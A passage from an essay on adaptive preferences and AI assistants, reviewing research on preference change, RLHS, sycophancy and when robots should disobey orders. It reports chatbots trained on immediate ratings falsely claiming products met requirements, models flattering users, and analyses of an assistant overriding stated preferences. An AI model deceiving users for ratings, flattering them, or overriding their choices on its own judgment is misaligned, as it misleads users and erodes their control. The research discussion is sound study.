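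The results are usually expressed as Cohen's d, which divides a difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. An earlier review of 18 studies found an effect of 0.61. Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that dealt with the objection and found an effect of 0.26 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42). *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40 (0.32 to 0.49). So choosing does seem to change liking, though less than psychologists once thought.

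Some experiments do not find the effect. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports an experiment that asked people to compare the items directly and found no change. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, used lotteries with real prizes. They first offered each lottery beside one that was plainly better or plainly worse, to control which lotteries people picked without deceiving anyone. Each person then made eight choices between these lotteries and new ones. Among 586 participants, those who had picked the original lotteries earlier chose them an average of 6.05 times out of 8, and those who had rejected them chose them 6.02 times. Perhaps it is harder for people to talk themselves into liking a lottery when the odds and prizes are written on the screen. The first choices also involved no sacrifice, so the experiment did not test Brehm's idea that giving up something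 good changes people's tastes.

It is also unclear how long any change lasts. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes an early study of job choices in which people liked the rejected job more after 4 minutes, preferred the chosen one more strongly after 15, and had returned to their original preferences after 90. *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* reports that changes in people's ratings of holiday destinations were still present two and a half to three years later. Izuma and Murayama doubt that the study's comparison group was adequate, because that group made its choices three years after the first session.

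All of these experiments concern options that people turned down, so they are more relevant to the man in the relocation case than to the woman in the wage case. Declining one job in the city may make him like the next one a little less, in which case his growing dislike would be partly a result of his own refusals. The woman never turned down the men's rate. Her own rate is more like Brehm's gift, which people did not come to like better just because it was theirs.

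An experiment with children comes closer to her position. Lumen Learning, a publisher of open textbooks, describes how an experimenter told children not to play with an attractive toy, threatening some mildly and others harshly. None of the children touched it. Afterwards, the mildly threatened children liked the toy less than they had before, and less than the harshly threatened children did. The change was still there several weeks later. Chen and Risen's objection does not apply here, because every child behaved in the same way and the experimenter did not sort them by their choices.

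The usual explanation is that a child who hears a harsh threat knows why she left the toy alone, while a child who hears a mild one needs another reason and decides that the toy wasn't much good. If adults respond similarly to pay, the woman might still want a rise if her employer had openly refused her one, but might not if her employer had never raised the subject. Pay is very different from toys, so the experiment shows at most that she could have adapted in this way.

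### Whose judgement to trust

People are usually the best judges of how their own lives feel, and healthy people's guesses about life with a disability are a poor substitute for disabled people's own reports. But people can be right about their feelings and still be wrong about their blood pressure or their pay. The woman knows better than any helper whether her rate upsets her, but a helper should check her payslips to find out how much she is losing.

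When the man says he would be unhappy elsewhere, he is, like the emergency staff, making a prediction about a life he has not lived. He may be picturing his first lonely week and forgetting that people make friends. An assistant should therefore trust his report that he likes his town more than his prediction that he would hate the city. The assistant's developer may know as little about life in the town as the man knows about life in the city, so the same caution applies to any assumption that he would be better off leaving.

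The people who rate an AI assistant's answers can be outsiders too. Suppose a paralysed man asks an assistant to help him choose a racing wheelchair, and most of the raters have never used a wheelchair. If they prefer the answer that begins with sympathy and suggests counselling, the assistant will learn to answer from their mistaken picture of his life. Ratings from wheelchair users would be a better guide.

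Some observations can help to separate a sound report from a mistaken one.

| What to observe | A sign that the report is sound | A sign that it is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| The missing option becomes available | The person understands it and still doesn't want it | The person's opinion of it rises at once |
| The option is withdrawn again | Their opinion of it stays the same | Their opinion falls again |
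| Specific questions about daily life | The answers fit the general rating | They reveal pain or shortages that the general rating hides |
| People who have lived both ways | Most of them give a similar judgement | Most of them judge the person's present situation to be much worse |

None of these signs is conclusive. If the woman's employer offered her the men's rate and she accepted it gladly, her earlier statement might have been sour grapes, or she might only have meant that her old rate was fine while nothing better was on offer. If she turned the offer down, it might be because she feared that her colleagues would resent her. Since choosing something can make people like it more, a helper should ask what she thinks of the higher rate when the offer arrives, before she accepts or refuses it.

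Often nobody can make the offer, and then the most practical test is to ask specific questions. An interviewer could have asked the widows near Calcutta how many meals they had eaten the day before and whether they could carry water home without stopping. An assistant could ask the woman whether her wages usually last until the end of the month. If she says she borrows from her sister in the last week, her pay is causing her a problem, even if she still says the rate is fine.

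## Do people still want what they asked for once they see the results?

People usually rate an assistant's answer as soon as they have read it. If the answer was advice about a purchase or a job, they find out only later whether it was good. By then they may no longer want what they asked for, but a developer who collected ratings only at the end of the conversation will not know that.

Researchers who look for such changes report three kinds of result. People may regret a choice, as the man in the relocation case would if he learned that his filter had hidden a job he would have taken. They may come to value something more or less than before without thinking they chose wrongly. After a month in another town, the man might need a smaller pay rise to move, yet still think he was right to stay while his mother was ill. Or researchers may judge that a person has ended up worse off, whatever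 the person thinks. Even a defender of deference should take regret and changed valuations seriously, because they come from the person's own standpoint, whereas the researchers' judgement depends on a standard that somebody else chose.

### Rating advice before and after it takes effect

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared two values that a rating of advice might reflect. Foresight value is what the person expects to gain when the conversation ends. Hindsight value is what a separate model of the world predicts they will gain. In slightly simplified notation:

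*Foresight value = E[U(s, z; θ)], with s ~ b(s | z)*

*Hindsight value = E[U(s, z; θ)], with s ~ P(s | w)*

Here s is the state of the world, such as whether a television has the resolution its buyer needs. The buyer's state of mind after the conversation is z, and their preferences are θ. U is the benefit they can expect from everything they do afterwards, with later benefits counting for less. The formulas differ only in where the probabilities of s come from. The first uses the buyer's beliefs, b, which depend on what the assistant said, and the second uses the world model, P, and its own information, w.

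An assistant that earns reward for foresight value can therefore increase its reward by making buyers too optimistic. It cannot increase hindsight value that way, because the world model's prediction ignores the sales talk. The world model may be wrong about televisions, but the assistant's answer doesn't affect those errors. Liang and colleagues built a training method on this idea, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), which shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a rating.

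The main test of RLHS was a shopping task. A chatbot could see the prices and eight features of three products, while a customer with a particular requirement had to ask about the features. The customer then bought one product or none. During training, a large language model played the customers. In the ordinary version, it rated the chatbot right after deciding what to buy. In the RLHS version, it first learned something about how the purchase had turned out.

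Liang and colleagues scored each decision separately from the rating:

- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product failed the customer's requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and the shop has these three. The prices are invented but fall within the study's ranges.

| Television | Resolution | Price | True utility if bought |
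|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8K | $1,850 | 1,500 / 1,850 = 0.81 |
| B | 8K | $1,500 | 1,500 / 1,500 = 1 |
| C | 4K | $1,000 | −1 |

If the chatbot claims that all three televisions have 8K resolution, the customer buys C. She believes she has found the cheapest suitable television, which would score 1, and gives the chatbot five stars. Her true utility is −1, as she will discover when she plugs it in. With an honest chatbot, she would have bought B, or, if none of the three had been suitable, bought nothing and scored 0. In one example from the study, the chatbot that had learned from immediate ratings said that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The RLHS chatbot said that none did.

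During training on immediate ratings, the ratings rose and true utility fell. The table gives the final averages for one small model, Llama 2 7B, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1. In PPO, the model keeps producing new answers and learning from their scores, while in DPO it learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

| Training | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
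| PPO, ratings after simulated outcomes | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, ratings after simulated outcomes | 0.35 | 0.18 |

No decision scores below −1 and only an unsuitable purchase scores below 0, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of the simulated customers bought something that did not meet their requirement. They were almost perfectly satisfied at the time. RLHS lowered satisfaction somewhat but raised true utility above zero. With PPO, true utility stayed above zero even when the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself, though it reached only 0.12.

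Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Half used a chatbot that had learned from immediate ratings, and half used one that had learned from simulated outcomes. Everyone rated the service out of 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

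| Measure | Immediate ratings | Simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same for both chatbots, so a company that looked only at them would have had no reason to prefer the better one. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, those ratings also did not correlate significantly with how well the decision turned out. The study is good evidence of regret, because the buyers' requirement stayed the same and they changed their minds after learning one fact. But the purchase was imaginary and the researchers had told participants what to look for, so nobody could take the television home and find that they did not care about 8K resolution.

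### Why better forecasts leave adaptation alone

RLHS replaces a person's forecast with a better one. Both formulas use the same θ, so the outcome is still judged by the preferences the person already had. This suits an untutored preference based on a bad forecast. If the man in the relocation case expects the loneliness of his first month to last forever, a simulated year in the other town could show him that it ends.

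The simulation would have to look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues proved that the estimated difference between two options lies within this distance of the true difference:

*γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)*

N is the number of steps the simulation looks ahead, r is the benefit at each step, and γ is the fraction of its value a benefit keeps for each step it is delayed. Suppose each month of the man's life is worth between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9. If the simulation covers only his first two months (N = 1), the estimated difference between moving and staying could be off by as much as 8.1 points, out of a possible 10. If it covers two years (N = 23), the error is at most 0.8.

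This guarantee covers only how far ahead the evaluator looks. The simulated events may still be unrealistic, since a language model may know little about the man's chances of making friends. He also wouldn't learn much from ordinary hindsight if he stayed. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, and the utility rule gave them 0 even if a perfect television had been available. Similarly, the man who keeps his filter on will learn how staying turned out, but he would need a simulation of the job he never saw to learn what he missed. If moving would also change what he cares about, the simulation would need a different θ for the man who moved, and someone would have to choose between the two θs.

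In the wage case, the woman may have predicted the results correctly. She asks for longer hours, and the simulation shows her working 40 hours and taking home 600 a week, as she expected. She gives the assistant a high rating, and training then makes it more likely to write letters asking for longer hours. Her rating after seeing the results would reflect any she disliked, such as exhaustion. The simulation could also show her that men earn 720 for the same hours, but if she already knew that and did not mind, her rating would not change.

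The utility rule would detect this kind of loss, which the ratings miss. A customer who pays $1,850 for television A scores 0.81 even if she is delighted with it, because the rule assumes that everybody would rather pay less. A developer could score the woman's pay in the same way, as 15/18, or 0.83, of what she ought to earn. But that score would rest on the developer's judgement rather than the woman's hindsight, and the judgement would need a defence like Nussbaum's or Sen's.

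### Do people prefer to be flattered?

Someone who takes flattering advice about a quarrel may never discover what is wrong with it, whereas a shopper discovers the fault in a television by switching it on. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The readers had voted against the writer in every case, but the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases on average.

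Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds. Half got a sycophantic model and half did not. On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also rated the quality of its answers about 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. An experiment in which 804 other people read about an invented dispute gave results in the same direction, with larger effects on their judgement.

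These experiments show that people rate flattery highly and that it can change what they intend to do, but not that people regret it. Participants answered straight after the conversation, and the researchers did not check later whether they had lost friends. The researchers, not the participants, judged that participants should have been more willing to apologise. They could cite the Reddit votes for the invented disputes, but in the live conversations they heard only one side, and some participants may have been right. However, the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and a participant might well object on learning that it had left this out.

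Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that the data developers train on favours flattery less strongly than people's high ratings of it might suggest. They took three sets of human choices between answers and used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two answers, the winning answer agreed more with the user in 28.4 per cent of pairs and less in 19.8 per cent, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap was 10.6 points in a set of crowdworkers' choices that Anthropic collected, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which used annotators from five countries. In all three sets, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally.

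Some of this preference for agreement was justified because the user was right. When the user made a mistaken claim about morality or other people, the results depended on who was asked and how. Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Raters therefore do not always seem to want flattery. Cheng's participants were discussing their own quarrels, which probably made flattery more tempting than usual.

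Developers can also introduce flattery without human raters, by having one model score another against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write criteria for values such as "social harmony", and some criteria rewarded answers that avoided correcting a user who was wrong. They trained a small model on criteria for 20 values. It agreed when it should not have in 39.9 per cent of tests, compared with 36.9 per cent when the criteria favoured the opposite of each value. However, they had picked values likely to have this effect, and for 20 values chosen at random the differences were not consistently in one direction.

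### Assistants that know their users

Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a question designed to invite agreement, sometimes with a one-paragraph profile of the fictional person asking it. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the increase came from information about the particular user.

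An assistant with a profile of the woman in the wage case might agree too readily when she says that everyone at her firm earns the same. The grading method would count that as a fault because the claim is false. If she says only that her rate is fine, agreeing with her would probably pass, since the method includes an instruction to respect genuine preferences but no way to question her contentment.

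The profiles were synthetic, and each test covered a single answer. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 real people who discussed their relationships with a Google DeepMind chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no information about them, a second group's had a memory of the previous days' conversations, and a third group's had a summary of a long survey they had filled in beforehand.

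People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot each day and found it more useful, at about the same rate. Personalisation had no detectable effect on how much they regretted their decisions or what they had shared. This is weak evidence about whether the advice was good, because five days is a short time in which to regret advice about a marriage. The result is also only a comparison between groups, so people in all three might have had regrets.

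Their valuations did change after the five days. People in all the groups were more willing to say that seeking friendship from a chatbot is acceptable. Those whose chatbot knew nothing about them, or remembered earlier conversations, also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, but there was no such drop for friends and experts among those whose chatbot had used the survey. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that draws on a survey seems more like a machine, and so is a poorer substitute for a friend. Since every group used a chatbot, the study cannot show how much of the change would have happened without one.

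### The flattering GPT-4o and the one people missed

ChatGPT users have objected both to flattery and to its absence. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, because it had made the model sycophantic. Anderson and colleagues cite such withdrawals as evidence that training for short-term approval can undermine users' trust. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, many users mourned the old model and complained that the new one was cold.

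The people who complained in August may not have been the people who complained in April, and the version of GPT-4o they missed was not the flattering update, which OpenAI had withdrawn months before. So the complaints don't show that users do not know what they want. The people who complained in August may have lost a companion that did them good, or they may have just missed something they were used to. Their objections are evidence of how they valued GPT-4o, and a developer should not dismiss them as addiction, but the objections don't show that GPT-4o was good for them. To find out, someone would have had to ask them again after some months without it.

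### Regret in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for second thoughts in what users wrote to Anthropic's assistant. They had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 to find out how often a conversation might "disempower" a user. By this they meant that it could lead the user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

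Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks were much more frequent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, occurring in about 8 per cent of them. In many of the troubling conversations, the user kept asking what to say to a partner and the assistant wrote complete messages.

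The classifiers found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent of all conversations. One group of about fifty users had sent messages that the assistant had drafted or coached to people they were dating, relatives or former partners. Many regretted it at once. Some wrote "It wasn't me", or said they should have trusted their intuition. This is closer than the shopping study to the regret that matters in ordinary life, because these users sent real messages that led to real quarrels.

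Signs that users had adopted a false belief and acted on it were more common, at 0.048 per cent. Some had ended relationships or lost money over conspiracies that the assistant had confirmed. Most of these users still held the false belief, so they did not see their actions as a mistake and expressed no regret. A developer who measured harm by counting regrets would therefore have rated these conversations as less harmful than one that led a user to send a former boyfriend an awkward text message and regret it.

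Approval ratings had a similar gap. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with at least a moderate risk of disempowerment. The Decoder reports that approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but not when they had adopted false beliefs. The fall is less informative than it looks because the classifiers used expressions of regret to identify those actions, and people who have just said they regret an answer are unlikely to praise it. Sharma and colleagues could also see regret only if users returned to the same conversation to express it, so they probably missed much of it.

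### Paying people to leave Facebook

Ratings and transcripts come from people who are still using the product. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to stop using Facebook for the four weeks before the American elections of November 2018, and then measured how much they valued it. Before the experiment, 2,743 Facebook users named the sum they would accept to deactivate their accounts. The economists took those who had asked for $102 or less, paid some of them to deactivate, and kept the others as a control group (City AM, *Every day, we vote with our clicks that we value Facebook*).

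People who left Facebook for four weeks spent more time with family and friends, and also more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported greater well-being. Afterwards, they kept using Facebook much less than before and valued it less. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*, the sum that users would accept to deactivate fell by 14 per cent.

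This change in valuation need not involve regret. Someone who now wants $86 to give up Facebook still values it quite highly, and may think their years on it were well spent. The change is better evidence than a rating because money was at stake and people kept using Facebook less when they were free to return. The finding may not apply to the keenest users, whom the $102 limit excluded.

We can't tell from the experiment why the valuation fell. People may have learned that life without Facebook was better than they had expected, which would make their earlier valuation untutored. They may have lost a habit, or they may have adapted to doing without Facebook, as the fox adapted to doing without grapes. Elster's test makes adaptation somewhat less likely, since these people could reopen their accounts at any time and still used Facebook less. But people who had simply lost the habit would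 also have used it less.

Akbulut's participants became more accepting of chatbots after using one for five days, while Allcott's participants valued Facebook less after four weeks without it. In each case, people moved towards what they had recently been doing. A preference formed after an experience is therefore not automatically more trustworthy than an earlier one, although it is usually better informed.

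An experiment like Allcott's could help the woman in the wage case learn what equal pay is worth to her, where a simulated outcome could not. Researchers could raise the pay of women in her position to the men's rate for four weeks, and ask them before and after how much they would need to be paid to give up the higher rate. If the sum rose sharply, the women's own answers would show that they valued equal pay more than they had thought. However, the researchers would then have to return them to the lower rate, and some women who hadn't minded it before would now mind.

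## Can a system recognise a mistaken preference, and what should it then do?

An experiment that raised women's pay for a month would be slow and expensive, and an assistant usually has to answer a request within seconds. What a person has already said and done may not be enough to identify a mistaken preference, because the same behaviour often fits several accounts of what the person wants, and some of those accounts call for opposite responses.

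### One request, two explanations

In the wage case, the woman may ask for longer hours because she is content with her rate, or because she wants the men's rate but thinks she has no chance of getting it. Suppose longer hours are worth 2 to her and the awkwardness of asking for a rise is worth −1. Asking for a rise is then worth q × v − 1, where v is how much she wants the men's rate and q is the chance she gives herself of getting it. The last column of the table uses the formula for noisy choice from the first section, with β = 1.

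| Explanation | v | q | Value of asking for a rise | Chance that she asks for hours instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content with her rate | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 95% |
| Wants more but thinks it impossible | 10 | 0 | −1 | 95% |
| Wants more and thinks she has an even chance | 10 | 0.5 | 4 | 12% |

Her request is strong evidence that she either doesn't want a rise or doesn't expect to get one. But she is equally likely to make it whether she is content or has given up hope, so the assistant can't tell from the request which is true. If it began by thinking the two explanations equally probable, it should still think so after a hundred such requests.

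Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, found the same gap in a model of people walking to a restaurant. One option, a noodle shop, had closed. If a walker did not believe the shop was open, her route was equally likely whether she loved or hated noodles.

The assistant could learn more if q changed. Suppose it told the woman that two colleagues had just won the men's rate, and she decided that her own chances were now even. If she had wanted more all along, she would probably ask for a rise, and if she was content she would still ask for hours. Asking her directly whether she would accept the higher rate might reveal the same thing. But neither method distinguishes a woman who has thought about money and doesn't need more from one who has adapted so completely that she no longer wants it, because v is zero in both cases.

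### Why more data may not help

A reward function that scores every outcome zero makes any behaviour optimal. To avoid such useless answers, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* suggested choosing a function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. The man in the relocation case has only ever applied for local jobs, so a system using this rule would infer that he very strongly dislikes distant ones. That answer is definite, but the strength of the dislike comes from the rule rather than from anything he did.

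Watching someone in different circumstances can narrow down which reward functions could explain their behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch confirmed that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward function. But they showed how to recover it from behaviour in sufficiently different environments, for people whose choices contain a particular kind of randomness.

That solution requires knowing how people depart from the best choice. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) modelled a person without assuming this knowledge. Their model has a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's errors. Any pair for which p(R) = π is a possible explanation of the observed behaviour π. Armstrong and Mindermann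 proved that for every behaviour and every reward function there is a planner that connects the two, because a planner can produce that behaviour whatever the person wants.

In the wage case, these explanations would all fit everything the woman does:

- She has no preferences at all, and would act this way regardless.
- She wants exactly what she does, and never makes a mistake.
- She wants the opposite of what she does, and always gets it wrong.

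A system cannot discard the absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and found that the absurd ones are among the simplest. A programmer who already has a description of the behaviour needs only a few more instructions to produce any of the three. Reversing both the wants and the planner also adds very little to the program's length, so a system cannot use simplicity to distinguish a sensible account of the woman's wants from its exact opposite.

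A sensible account is likely to be long, because people err in complicated ways. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers, which were irrelevant, changed what they would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. A full account of people's errors would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann could only argue for this part of their case, not prove it, because nobody has formally defined a sensible account.

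They concluded that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about who is being irrational. But their judgements also vary between cultures, and in one study some people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. An account of someone's errors therefore partly reflects the assumptions of whoever wrote it. Whether or not a developer lists accepting unequal pay among the woman's possible errors, the developer has made a judgement about what she is entitled to.

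### Models of people who make mistakes

Evans and colleagues had put assumptions of this kind into a model. Their simulated walkers could have false beliefs and could discount the future in a way that made them abandon their plans. If a person values a reward d days away at its amount divided by 1 + d, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so they would rather have $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now, while $100 in 30 days is worth only $3.23, so they would rather wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100.

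In one example, a walker ended up at a doughnut shop on two trips out of three and at a vegetarian café on the other. A model that allowed only for random errors inferred that she preferred doughnuts. The model of Evans and colleagues gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café but had given in to temptation on the way. In an experiment, 120 people explained similar routes after seeing evidence that the walker liked the café. They too rated temptation as the most plausible explanation.

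The method can find only the kinds of error that its designers build into the model. If a walker had stopped wanting to eat at the café because she could never afford it, the model would infer that she liked doughnuts.

Researchers have since added other kinds of error. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes some irrational behaviour to imperfect memory, and describes a way to estimate from a person's actions how limited their memory is and what they mistakenly believe as a result. The paper acknowledges that its model of memory is probably too simple for realistic people. It also assumes that the user already knows how the environment works, but the man in the relocation case doesn't yet know what life in other towns is like.

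His inexperience is closer to the problem in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026). The paper considers someone who is still discovering what they like, such as a film-goer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The system sees each choice but not how much the person enjoyed it.

If a system knows only that a person's choices get closer to the best option, on average, with experience, it can do well by predicting that the best option is whatever the person chose last. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that no method is guaranteed to learn how much the person values the other options, however long it watches the person choose. To estimate those values, they needed the stronger assumption that the person's own estimates approach the true values and that the person's choices vary around those estimates in a known way.

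Under either assumption, experience corrects the person's mistakes, but the man's filter prevents this. Even if a distant job would suit him better, he will never try one, so his choices will never improve. A system that assumed he was learning would take his hundredth local application as good evidence that local jobs were best for him.

### Testing people and asking them

A system that can't learn enough by watching could try an experiment. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, modelled a user who repeatedly chooses between options and may misperceive how they turn out. Suppose 80 per cent of evenings in the city go well, but a newcomer notices only half of the good ones. He will behave exactly like an unbiased newcomer to a city where 40 per cent of evenings go well. Biechy and colleagues proved that nobody who sees only the choices can tell these two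 people apart. In their simulations, classifiers that tried were right half the time, no better than guessing.

Confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, is easier to expose. In the model, the system repeatedly makes the user's favourite option fail. An unbiased user soon gives up on it, while a biased user discounts the failures and keeps choosing it. In one set of simulations, 16 forced failures in a row separated the two types almost completely. But the test cannot detect that the newcomer misses half of the good evenings, because he sees the bad ones accurately.

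To run this test on the man in the relocation case, an assistant would have to sabotage his applications for local jobs. Biechy and colleagues would strictly prohibit fabricated outcomes, and they expect that 16 failures would frustrate real users or drive them away. They also warn that someone who persists may be right.

Asking questions is much less objectionable. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, built a system that asks, for example, whether a person likes hot or cold drinks with meals, and turns the answers into short written rules. It asks again if its decisions go wrong more often than expected. The 30 people who tried it found this less effort than giving continual feedback.

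However, the system assumes that preferences are stable and that the user's verdict on each decision is correct. It also rejects any new rule that would do worse on decisions the user has already judged. If the man began to want distant jobs, his earlier refusals could count against a rule that fits his new preference. Questions can also influence the answers. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites earlier work on how people can form a preference while being asked about it. If the woman has never thought about the men's rate, her answer may express a preference she formed only when asked.

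### When it helps to disobey

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, calculated what people lose if a robot always follows orders. In their model, a person knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. One robot obeys every order, while another uses the orders to estimate what the person values and takes the action that scores best on that estimate.

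If the second robot has a correct model of the person and makes the best use of the evidence, it never does worse on average than the obedient one, and it does better unless the person always gives the best order. With people who make more mistakes, its advantage is eventually larger but takes longer to appear, because their orders are less reliable evidence of what they want.

A wrong model can reverse this advantage. Suppose the man cares about both a job's pay and how near it is to his mother, and he tells the assistant to apply for the local job.

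| Job | Pay | Nearness to his mother | Total value to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Distant | 7 | 0 | 7 |

An assistant that models only pay compares 3 points with 7, treats his order as a slip, and applies for the distant job, which leaves him 1 point worse off. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models lacked things the person cared about could do worse than obedient robots. Robots whose models included irrelevant things still did better than obedient robots, and they followed orders more often than they would have with the correct model. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too much rather than too little.

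Misjudging how often people make mistakes mattered less. One of the simpler robots acts on the values that make the person's orders most probable, and its actions don't change with the error rate its designers assume.

This robot can also check whether its model is missing features. With a good model, it will nearly always obey the first order it receives. Milli and colleagues had it obey ten orders and calculate, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the first. If it would often have disobeyed, its model was probably missing something, so it went on obeying.

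The robots in this study correct for the difference between what people want and what they order. That could help the man if he forgot that his filter hides a job one street past the boundary. But in the wage case, the woman's order may match what she wants, and the doubt is about the preference itself. A better estimate of her values would only make the robot more confident that it should ask for longer hours.

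### Deferring, informing or overriding

Even a system that cannot be sure has to do something. Suppose an assistant puts the chance that a stated preference is mistaken at 0.3. Overriding the preference gains 10 if it is mistaken and loses 8 if it is sound. Informing the person costs 1 in time and irritation, and gains the same 10 if a mistaken person then revises the preference. These are the expected results, with deferring counted as zero:

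- Deferring: 0
- Overriding: 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 8 = −2.6
- Informing, if every mistaken person revises: 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2
- Informing, if one mistaken person in five revises: 0.3 × 0.2 × 10 − 1 = −0.4

If everyone with a mistaken preference revises it when informed, which fits untutored preferences, informing is clearly best. If only one in five revises, as we might expect with adaptive preferences, informing is worse than deferring. The two options do equally well when one in three revises.

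For simplicity, the example assumes that someone knows what counts as a mistake and can put every gain and loss on a single scale. It also assumes that the only objection to overriding a preference is the results, although Griffin, for one, thought that deciding for oneself is valuable in itself. Finally, it assumes that information never misleads anyone whose preference was sound to begin with.

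If we drop this last assumption, informing looks less attractive. Suppose the assistant talks one in ten people with sound preferences into changing them, and each loses 8. The value of informing then falls by 0.7 × 0.1 × 8, or 0.56, from 2 to 1.44 if every mistaken person revises, and from −0.4 to −0.96 if one in five does.

The original figures also have the uncomfortable implication that the assistant should override people sooner if they are harder to persuade. Overriding becomes better than deferring once the chance of a mistake exceeds 8/18, or about 0.44. If every mistaken person would revise their preference when informed, informing is still better than overriding until that chance reaches 0.875. If only one in five would, informing is never the best choice, and the assistant should switch from deferring to overriding at about 0.44. A designer who thinks it wrong to act against someone's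 will could add a penalty for overriding. With a penalty of 5, overriding would not beat deferring until the chance of a mistake exceeded about 0.72.

### Helping people to reconsider

If few mistaken people revise their preferences when told the facts, an assistant could offer them something more persuasive, such as a trial they can reverse. Suppose a trial imposes a burden of 2, compared with 1 for informing, but leads four out of five mistaken people to revise. Its expected value is 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 0.4, which is better than informing or deferring.

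These numbers are invented, but a trial could work where information does not, because it provides experience as well as facts. If someone has stopped wanting a thing because they couldn't have it, a trial lets them have it for a while. People with sound preferences lose little, since they can go back to what they had.

In the relocation case, after a week with the filter off, the assistant should switch it back on unless the man asks to keep it off. If it stayed off by default, he might leave it that way through inertia, and the assistant would mistake this for a change of mind. The assistant cannot offer the woman a month at the men's rate, but it could draft two letters, one asking only for longer hours and the other also asking for the men's rate. Reading the second letter wouldn't commit her to anything, and it might help her picture herself asking for that rate.

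Hearing from people who chose differently might also help. The man mostly meets people who stayed in his town or came back to it, because those who left and were happy live somewhere else. The woman may know a colleague who asked for a rise and was refused, but nobody at another firm who asked and got it. Meeting someone who got one could make the higher rate seem possible for someone like her, which a table of wages would not. But an assistant that chooses whom people hear from can mislead them. If a third of those who leave the man's town regret it, about a third of the accounts it shows him should come from people who regret leaving.

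A high rate of revision does not show that the assistant is helping. Suppose 30 people in every 100 are mistaken, and a very persuasive assistant changes the minds of all 30, along with half of the other 70, so that 65 people revise their preferences. On the figures above, the 30 mistaken people gain 300 points, the 35 others who changed their minds lose 280, and informing everybody takes away another 100. The group ends up 80 points worse off than if the assistant had said nothing. Training the assistant to maximise revisions would encourage it to change people's minds whether or not they were mistaken.

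### Treating disagreement as a mistake

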